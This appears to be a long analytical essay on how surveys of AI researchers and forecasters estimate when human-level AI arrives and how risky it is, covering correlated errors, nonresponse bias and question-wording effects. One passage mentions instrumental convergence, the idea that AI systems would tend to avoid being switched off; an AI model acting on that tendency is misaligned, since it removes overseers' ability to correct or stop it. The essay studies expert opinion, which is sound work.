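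ESPAI data contain one sign that researchers with similar backgrounds share errors. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who earned it in North America. HLMI can arrive on only one date, so at least one group must be wrong on average. Surveying more people with the same background would not correct that error.

Language models could become another shared source if many forecasters ask the same few systems for advice. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 991 people and six forecasting questions. Participants who could consult an assistant built on a leading model made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group, whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. Accuracy improved even when the assistant was designed to be overconfident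 and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The researchers also tested whether the assistants made the crowd less wise by making its predictions more alike, and found no consistent evidence that they did. This is weak reassurance, because the experiment had only six questions and one of them had a large effect on the results.

Using different models may not restore much independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44 in the formula for the effective number of judges. Respondents' use of models probably had little effect on ESPAI's 2023 answers, since ChatGPT was less than a year old, but organisers of future surveys will need to ask respondents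 whether they consulted a model.

### When forecasts move together

The HLMI date shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 editions. Researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so inviting more people does not by itself explain the shift. Researchers had changed their minds, and the launch of ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause.

A common shift like this does not prove that errors are correlated. If a storm appears on the radar, every weather forecaster should raise their estimated chance of rain. Suppose two people expect an event in 2060 and 2070, and after some news both move their dates ten years earlier. Both become more accurate if the event happens in 2045 and less accurate if it happens in 2075. Whether their errors are correlated depends on the true date, which we can't tell from the shift alone.

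The shift sets a minimum size for the error. Since 2060 and 2047 are 13 years apart, at least one of them must miss the actual arrival of HLMI by six and a half years or more. The date for full automation of labor moved by 48 years, so at least one of those figures must be off by 24 years or more. The researchers may still have reasoned well. A 50% date is the year by which they consider the event as likely as not to have happened, and the 2022 figure may have been the best reading of the evidence available then. But anyone who had planned around that figure would have had to revise the plan a year later, despite the researchers' thousands of years of combined experience.

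Forecasters moved together again in November 2026, and this time the cause is easier to trace. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying progress at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the team member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

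Other people revised their dates after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers new forecasts from the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, as well as many sceptics. Because these revisions followed the same report, they don't independently confirm one another. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR explicitly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and the public version of the report left out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. If the true speed-up was near the bottom of the range, everyone who relied on the headline estimate revised their dates too far at the same time.

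Several kinds of evidence could help to tell a sound response to news from a shared overreaction:

- **Later outcomes.** If the news was informative, the revised forecasts should beat the old ones on questions that have since resolved.
- **The direction of later revisions.** A good forecast already includes any change that its maker can foresee, so its next revision should be as likely to go one way as the other, allowing for size. Regular reversals suggest overreaction, while a long run in one direction suggests that forecasters respond too slowly.
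- **Different sources.** Agreement means more if forecasters who rely on other evidence make the same revision.
- **Random exposure.** Organisers could show earlier results or a news report to a random half of respondents and measure how far their answers move.

The evidence so far is thin. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, but three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that two forecasters had moved their median dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, largely because of METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method and added forecasts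 based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Combining methods makes a forecast less vulnerable to an error in any one of them, although the November revision relied heavily on a single report.

In ESPAI, the forecast dates for specific tasks moved much less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 editions, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average change was one year. The 11 later dates count against a general wave of excitement as the explanation. But dates moved most on the broad questions, where there is least to check an answer against. Part of the reason is that dates decades away have more room to move, so the pattern fits real news about general abilities as well as a change of mood.

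### Why one event cannot reveal the error correlation

Suppose HLMI arrives in 2037 and a large survey's average forecast turns out to be ten years too late. Nobody could calculate ρ from that result. Errors particular to each respondent nearly cancel in a large survey, so the ten years must be the sum of B, the bias that recurs on every such question, and an error that respondents share on this question alone. We can't tell from one event how much each contributed.

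With many resolved questions, we can begin to distinguish a steady bias from errors that people share on a particular question. If a large panel's average errors on four questions are 9, 11, 10 and 10 years too late, it has a steady bias of about 10 years. If they are 10 years too late, 12 too early, 9 too late and 7 too early, the bias is about zero, but everyone's answers to each question are shifted in the same direction by about 10 years. If individual answers to each question in the second case also have a standard deviation of 30 years, ρ, the shared fraction of the variance, is about 100/(100 + 900), or 0.1.

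Four questions are far too few to estimate the variance of the shared components reliably. If these components follow a bell curve and the questions are unrelated, the typical error in an estimate from K questions is √(2/(K − 1)) of the true variance, or about 80% with four questions, 50% with nine and 20% with 51. Kohli could measure how much the language models' errors overlapped because there were many test items, each with 100 human judgments for comparison. AI forecasts provide fewer items, and many resolve together because one advance in language models can settle questions about translation, essays and programming at once. The results so far do suggest errors in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

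A short record also makes it risky to correct for correlation by giving some experts more weight. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains why simple methods often do better in practice. Estimating each expert's skill and correlations from a handful of past cases introduces errors, and the harm from these can exceed the benefit of unequal weights.

An estimate of ρ from tasks that AI mastered within a few years may also be too low for HLMI, because a longer period leaves more time for unforeseen events that make everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

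## Whether the respondents bring different information

ESPAI's respondents disagree widely, which may be because they know different things or because they are guessing. Averaging their answers can bring the estimate closer to the truth if they know different things, but if they are guessing, it only cancels the noise and leaves what they all already knew.

The answers alone don't show which kind of disagreement a survey has found. Suppose someone tosses ten coins, shows each of ten people a different coin, and asks them how many landed heads. Anyone who saw heads should count that coin plus half of the other nine, and answer 5.5. Anyone who saw tails should answer 4.5. If eight coins landed heads, the mean answer is 5.3. If the ten people had instead seen no coins and each picked 4.5 or 5.5 at random, they could also have given eight answers of 5.5 and two of 4.5, but their mean would contain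 no information about the coins.

An average can also lose most of what a crowd knows. The ten people who each saw a coin could work out that the answer is eight by telling each other what they saw, but averaging their estimates moves the group's estimate only from 5 to 5.3. Looking at who the respondents are and what reasons people give for such forecasts therefore helps in judging how much knowledge is behind ESPAI's averages.

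### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part, compared with 17% in 2022. AI Impacts considers this normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. To check, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

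| Group | Participation in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee |

The survey probably loses the most information by having too few industry researchers. People inside AI companies may know about unreleased models, failed experiments and spending plans that academics cannot read about. LEAP has the same problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals in its sampling pool (3.5%) took part, compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded.

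ESPAI's respondents also had fairly little experience. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so about half had seen progress in that area first-hand only since about 2018.

### Where opinion differs

The clearest difference is regional. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Their median probability of extremely good outcomes was 15%, against 10% for North Americans. On the direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment, their median was 10%, against 5% for North Americans and Europeans. They seem to believe that AI will have larger effects in both directions, although all three groups gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI the same median probability of 5%.

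Because researchers in Asia respond less often, the survey slightly underrepresents the view that HLMI is near. People with first degrees from Asia made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%, and the average predicted date would have been less than a year earlier. The regional gap could come from different evidence, such as closer contact with different companies, or from a different general attitude to technology. ESPAI's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

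Other differences in background matter less. The median respondent in both industry and academia gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% probability. Grace and colleagues found that citations and time in the field had no significant effect on predicted HLMI dates, but they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

They also conclude that seniority has little effect on views about risk. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The share falls with time in the field, from 54% of people with at least five years to 48% of those with at least twenty. Even so, a full turnout of senior researchers would probably have changed the risk figures only slightly and brought in few new views.

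### Whether worried researchers answer more

Some critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer, which would inflate the risk figures. Even a modest difference in response rates would matter. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only half of those invited, and any larger difference would push the median for all invited researchers below 5%. At an overall response rate of 15%, about 17% of the more worried researchers would have responded, compared with 13% of the rest. The survey's participation gaps by sex and by type of employer are larger than this difference.

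In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that few people can have left because the questions about extinction annoyed them, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and answered nothing, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace also considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median would still be 5%.

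These replies cover only people who opened the questionnaire. Grace's best evidence on those who ignored the invitation is the 5% median among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. People who have discussed a subject a few times at most are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so it is hard to attribute the 5% to people who responded because they were worried about AI. Other kinds of selection remain possible. For instance, people who expect AI to change the world may be more curious about a survey on its future.

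But the same result weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert knowledge, because the figure may depend little on what respondents had learned about the risk.

Grace adds that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines, which limits how many can be AI safety specialists. But Grace and colleagues count 1,113 respondents, about 40% of the total, who had thought about the subject either "a lot" or "a great deal", and the questionnaire described "a lot" as enough to have one's own views.

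The paper's figures on how these people differ from the rest appear to contain an error. One table reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table in the same appendix gives the first group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% answered above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict, because only 41% of the group supposedly answered above 10%, yet its median was 15%.

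Most likely, the 71% and the 41% were swapped, and "more than 10%" should read "10% or more". These corrections would resolve both conflicts. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would be 41% among people who had thought a lot and 34% among those who had thought little, which fits the 38% for all respondents. This is an inference from the published tables, and anyone can check it against the anonymised data the team released. If it is right, people who had thought a lot were only a little more worried on this question. On the direct extinction questions, their median was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought little.

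LEAP provides separate evidence that people already interested in AI risk are more likely to take part. Its organisers checked for ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been interested in AI risk. Under a broad definition that included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, 14% of the invited experts had such ties, compared with 28% of those who responded.

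Giving these respondents less weight to match the invitation list hardly changed the overall forecasts. However, LEAP's first three surveys covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and driverless taxis. Forecasts of extinction may depend more on whether a person belongs to a movement concerned about it.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

LEAP also measures how much of the overall uncertainty comes from disagreement. On many questions, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range, such as the value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The organisers fit a distribution to each expert's answers, pool all the distributions, and split the variance of the pool into two parts:

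total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

Across all the LEAP questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 51% of the variance came from disagreement between experts and 49% from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. A simple example gives a similar split. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100. Each mean is 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total.

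In the coin example, each person has seen one coin and is still unsure about the other nine, so disagreement makes up only about a tenth of the total variance. In general, if everyone starts from the same public knowledge and reasons correctly, disagreement can't make up a larger share of the variance than private knowledge has removed. For disagreement to reach the 51%, each expert would need enough private knowledge to resolve about half of the uncertainty that public information leaves.

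That is hard to believe about a question such as how much American electricity AI will use in 2030. More plausibly, experts interpret the same evidence differently or state ranges that are too narrow. The public's forecasts support this view. Disagreement makes up 63% of the variance in those forecasts, although the public presumably has less private knowledge about AI than the experts do.

The experts' written reasons contain examples of both kinds of disagreement. Two experts who had seen the same events disagreed about the next five years. One looked back at the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release and saw no grounds to expect rapid progress. The other thought that progress in roughly the same period had been immense, and that the next five years could bring highly autonomous systems.

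Respondents did have different information on another question, whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Experts who thought this likely often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Most of the doubters did not mention the remark or gave it little weight. Many instead cited a rule that at least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the prize. Each side could have learned something from the other's reasons, and when respondents' information differs in this way, each of them adds more to the group's forecast.

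### What AI researchers may not know

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. A forecast of extinction depends on what AI systems will be able to do, whether people can control them, how well institutions respond to early accidents, and how easily an attacker could cause mass deaths. A career spent publishing at machine-learning conferences mostly prepares someone to judge the first of these.

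Many AI experts also don't know the main arguments about controlling AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

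Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people may look them up because they are already worried. Some experts may also know the idea without knowing its name. Many AI researchers think the worried people are the ones who lack knowledge. In ESPAI's 2023 edition, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

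*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much non-technical knowledge could matter. In this survey, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the American economy, both overall and under three scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. They also said how likely each scenario was. This design separates disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects.

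Suppose everyone expects growth of 2% a year if AI progress is slow. If two people agree that rapid progress would mean 4% growth but put its probability at 20% and 40%, they will forecast 2.4% and 2.8% overall. If two others both put its probability at 30% but think it would mean 3% and 7% growth, they will forecast 2.3% and 3.5%. The second pair disagrees more, and better knowledge of AI research would not help them agree.

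Karger and colleagues found that experts, like the second pair, disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than about how fast AI would improve. On average, economists put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. If progress is rapid, they expect economic growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they are much less sure of these forecasts than of their overall ones.

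These results concern economic growth and jobs, but the pace of AI progress may matter more for catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Their median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. They also disagreed about institutions, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale could happen.

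Security knowledge matters too. When LEAP asked about smaller disasters, those with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An engineer who runs a power grid may know more than someone who trains language models about how such a failure would spread.

Surveying a wider range of experts might not change the average forecasts. LEAP compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another on every forecast that clearly indicates faster or slower AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. If economists and computer scientists do give similar forecasts,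 a survey would gain more by collecting their reasons than by adding their forecasts to the average.

AI researchers may also lack practice in forecasting. ESPAI offers each participant a flat $50, while LEAP adds prizes for accuracy and plans to show participants how their earlier forecasts turned out. LEAP's experts also spend a median of 44 minutes on five or six questions, almost three times as long as ESPAI's respondents spend on their whole questionnaire. In the XPT, superforecasters, who have the most practice, gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts.

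### When selection sets the answer

A small survey from February 2026 shows how much the choice of respondents can change a risk estimate. The organisers of a summit on existential risk questioned the leaders and prominent thinkers attending, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, so the figures are not directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

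They also gave early dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2033 for the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 from LEAP's experts, in a survey that began two months later. That median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

The two definitions of AGI differ in ways that have opposite effects on the forecast dates. The summit's definition required AI to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones, which several respondents said made their dates later. LEAP left out physical work but required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every other occupation, and asked when most of the panel would agree that this had happened.

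Selection alone could produce a gap in risk estimates as large as the one between the summit and ESPAI. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, with a median of 5%. If only those at 10% or above go on to work on existential risk, the median in that field will be 36%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The summit's organisers note that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work.

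The summit's guests may still be right. They have probably spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone in ESPAI's sample, and some may have raised their estimates because of what they learned. But a researcher who studies the same arguments and finds them weak will usually work on something else and not attend the summit, so the summit's median leaves out many of these lower estimates.

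## How question wording changes the forecast dates

A survey's average can change because different people answer or because the same people get a different question. If the wording moves everyone's answers in the same direction, the effect is part of B, the shared error, and adding respondents does not reduce it.

AI Impacts varies the wording of its survey questions at random. In its 2023 survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2116, depending on the question. A survey that uses only one wording can't detect this effect.

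### Asking for a year or for a probability

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 875 people estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach fixed levels, and 837 estimated its probability within fixed numbers of years. The first group's combined curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two.

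The gap exists in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. In Adamczewski's tables, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years group, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two question wordings. One group estimated how many years it would take for an event to become 50% likely, and its median answer was 20 years. The other group estimated the chance of the event within 20 years, and its median answer was 30%. If researchers had settled views that they could report either way, the second median should have been about 50%, because half of the first group gave answers that imply at least a 50% chance within 20 years, and random assignment should make the two groups' views similar.

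Chance differences between the groups are far too small to explain the 17-year gap between the dates the two wordings produced. If one person's date typically differs from the group's average by 30 years, the average of about 850 people would vary by about one year from sample to sample, and the difference between two such averages by about a year and a half. The published results fit this rough estimate. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original venues with those from the four new ones, the HLMI dates differed by only three months.

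The effect also appears in forecasts for retail salespeople. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

The wording effect seen in 2023 also appeared in earlier surveys. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that the two wordings gave different results on every forecasting question in the 2016 edition, and in the pilot studies before it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate sample surveyed in 2019. Their survey defined human-level AI differently, as machines outperforming the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The fixed-probabilities wording made the expected wait 57% shorter. Wording was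 also the only factor that significantly predicted the answer when they analysed respondents' backgrounds and the survey's features together.

One survey, however, found no significant difference between the two wordings. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never", which the team thinks may have made their dates earlier, so the lack of a significant gap is more surprising. The researchers' raw medians did differ in the usual direction. Those asked for the probability by 2100 gave 70%, while those asked when the probability would reach 90% gave 2100. The effect of wording seems to vary with the event or the years offered, so a standard factor of two cannot correct for it.

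It isn't clear why the effect occurs. Asking how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90% may imply that it will, which could lead people to give earlier dates. But ESPAI's respondents could write "never", and the dates also differed by a factor of two at the 10% point, where this implication should matter less.

Psychologists have also documented this difference. In their paper on the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues cite work by Thomas Wallsten, Joe Tidwell and others on eliciting forecasts of uncertain quantities, and conclude that this research gives no clear guidance on which wording is more accurate. They note that psychologists who study forecasting use the fixed-years wording, while recent surveys on HLMI had used fixed probabilities. Comparing ESPAI's combined dates with those older surveys therefore means comparing a mixture of wordings with fixed probabilities alone,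 which tend to give earlier dates.

### Every task and every occupation

The dates for HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) are much further apart, at 2047 and 2116. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks of any occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, and its probability by any year should be at least as high. FAOL could come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation. But the respondents' date for FAOL is 69 years later than their date for HLMI, which the definitions seem to rule out.

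The raw medians from Adamczewski's tables show the conflict under both wordings.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent asked about tasks thought machines would very probably be able to do every task within 50 years, while the median respondent asked about jobs gave only a 10% chance that machines could do every job within 40. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts chose them at random from the same pool. The gap between the two forecast dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it can't be an accident of one survey.

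The more plausible explanation for the gap is that respondents read "every task" narrowly, for example as the self-contained problems on which researchers test AI. If so, the 2047 date answers an easier question than the one AI Impacts asked. Another explanation is that an occupation may be more than its tasks. A surgeon decides whether to operate, coordinates a team and takes responsibility when something goes wrong, and a list of separate procedures would leave this out. But deciding and coordinating are also tasks, and in both definitions AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. This explanation would therefore work only if jobs had some other part, covered by neither category, that resisted automation for decades.

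In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest two other ways respondents may have misread the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. This fits poorly with the jobs they named as likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56, and no mainly manual category was in the top five. Respondents may also have estimated when machines would be adopted instead of when they would be feasible, despite the instructions. The published results provide no similar way to check this.

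The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who fears a war or an economic collapse would therefore give later dates for FAOL. If there is no disruption, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI, so the overall chance of FAOL should be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years group, the mean chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, the chance of no disruption could be at most roughly 35% (12.3/34.7), which leaves at least a 65% chance of disruption within 20 years. The same calculation with the ten-year answers, 18.3% and 6.0%, gives at least a 67% chance within ten years. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the coming decade, so the instruction explains only a small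 part of the gap.

Question order is a more plausible explanation. The FAOL question followed questions about particular jobs, including one that respondents expected to be among the last automated. FAOL can't arrive before that job is automatable, so a late date for the job requires a late date for FAOL. The HLMI question didn't prompt respondents to think of the hardest case. Changes between editions fit this explanation. Among people given the fixed-probabilities wording, the average date for the last job, excluding extreme answers, moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The FAOL date moved about 38 years earlier and the HLMI date about 12. The 32-year estimate is very imprecise, though, with an interval from 5 to 59 years.

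Asking respondents to name the last job to be automated can't be the whole explanation either. In the 2023 results, the forecast dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI, although respondents gave those dates before they had to think of a last job. Picturing any particular job may be enough to bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

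If the FAOL dates are later because respondents first think about jobs that are hard to automate, those dates could be the better ones, since full automation depends on the hardest job. But people who have just imagined a job that will last for a century may also give it too much weight. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking a random half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first, and by asking some of the FAOL group about all occupations without any preceding examples. If the two groups then gave similar dates, question order would be responsible for most of the gap.

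Asking about jobs doesn't always produce late dates. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked about machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That standard is much lower than FAOL because it requires only typical performance in most professions, so the result is weak evidence of how the FAOL date would change without the preceding questions.

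Such differences are easy to miss. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives Müller and Bostrom's definition as ESPAI's definition of HLMI. This makes the 69-year gap look less puzzling than it is, because most professions could well become automatable long before all of them do. Readers can also misunderstand what an answer measures. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that LEAP's scenario question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the institute presented the results as probabilities.

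### Extrapolating from past progress

AI Impacts also used a third method to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, without asking for a forecast. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, how many years they had worked in it, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts then assumed a constant pace of progress. For example, if someone had worked in speech recognition for five years and thought it had covered a quarter of the distance in that time, the whole distance would take 20 years, leaving 15.

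The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues regard it as an overestimate for the areas concerned, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half. The projection may also be too long because the published formula divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives a total that includes the years already worked. If the team did not subtract those years, the projection is about five years too long for someone with the median experience.

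But the figure could be much too short for human-level AI as a whole. HLMI requires every task, so it depends on the slowest area, not the typical one. If half of all areas reach human level within 19 years but the last takes 90, the extrapolation and the FAOL date would both be about right, and the HLMI date would be far too early. However, a single successful method could also automate the remaining tasks while most areas are still far from their own goals. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas has to reach human level first, but they think it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own field to get there much earlier or later than AI in general.

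The extrapolation therefore gives the HLMI date only mild support. Respondents had the advantage of judging progress they had seen, but they also made the forecasts, and the same optimism or pessimism may have shaped both their forecasts and their sense of how far a field still has to go.

### What mixing the wordings achieves

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace says that the team uses several wordings to mitigate the inconsistency between them. For HLMI, the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers count equally. This works if one wording gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late by a similar amount. If the evidence supported 2040, the combined date of 2047 would be seven years too late, and if it supported 2057, the combined date would be ten years too early. If both wordings err in the same direction, combining them leaves most of the error.

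Adding respondents does not reduce the error that comes from question wording, so a survey with two wordings averages only two such errors. If the wordings are independent draws from a large set whose errors average out to zero, the variance of a single wording's error can be estimated as d²/2, where d is the gap between the two forecast dates. Averaging the two dates halves this variance to d²/4, so the typical error of the combined date is half the gap, or 8.5 years. Two draws give only a crude estimate, but it is several times the sampling error of a year or so. Halving the 8.5-year error would take about eight wordings from the same set.

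Even this calculation assumes that the wordings are drawn from some larger set. AI Impacts can check how well its respondents represent the researchers it invited, but no such population of questions exists. Nobody can therefore say whether two wordings are representative or how much weight each should get, and the even-odds date depends on the weights.

| Question or mixture in 2023 | Years away | Date |
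|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities wording | 17 | 2040 |
| Progress in respondents' own areas, extrapolated | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both wordings | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed-years wording | 34 | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL in equal shares | 50 | 2073 |
| FAOL, both wordings | 93 | 2116 |

Adamczewski calculated the 2073 date, which also depends on his use of medians to combine the answers. He argues that the team should treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and publish a single result. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. The date would have been earlier if he had counted each answer once. Neither choice is wrong, because the number of respondents to each question reflects how AI Impacts designed the questionnaire, not which question is better.

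Adamczewski argues for combining them partly because people can pick whichever of the two results suits them. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He also argues that the survey team has already accepted the principle of combining results, since it combines answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. But those two wordings ask about the same event in different units, while respondents may think the questions about tasks and occupations describe different events. If they do, the combined date of 2073 isn't a forecast for either event. Publishing all the dates side by side would still allow selective quotation, but it would not hide the disagreement.

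Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable". On this view, most researchers have no date in mind until someone asks, and they work one out from whatever the question brings up. The survey would then be measuring their response to the question more than a belief they already held. People can still construct a sensible estimate on the spot, but even careful sampling would not uncover a single true average opinion about when human-level AI will arrive.

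Outcomes could help show which wording produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts used both wordings for its 39 specific tasks, so it can compare the two groups' forecasts as the predicted dates arrive. But if AI progresses faster than nearly everyone expected, whichever wording gives earlier dates will score better, even if it doesn't improve people's judgment. The same wording might do worse on a question where progress is slow.

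Wording affects comparisons between survey editions less than it affects the dates themselves. If a wording shifts every edition's dates by the same amount, the shift cancels out when editions are compared. In 2023, even the fixed-years group, which gave later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. A change in the mix of wordings therefore cannot fully explain the move towards earlier dates.

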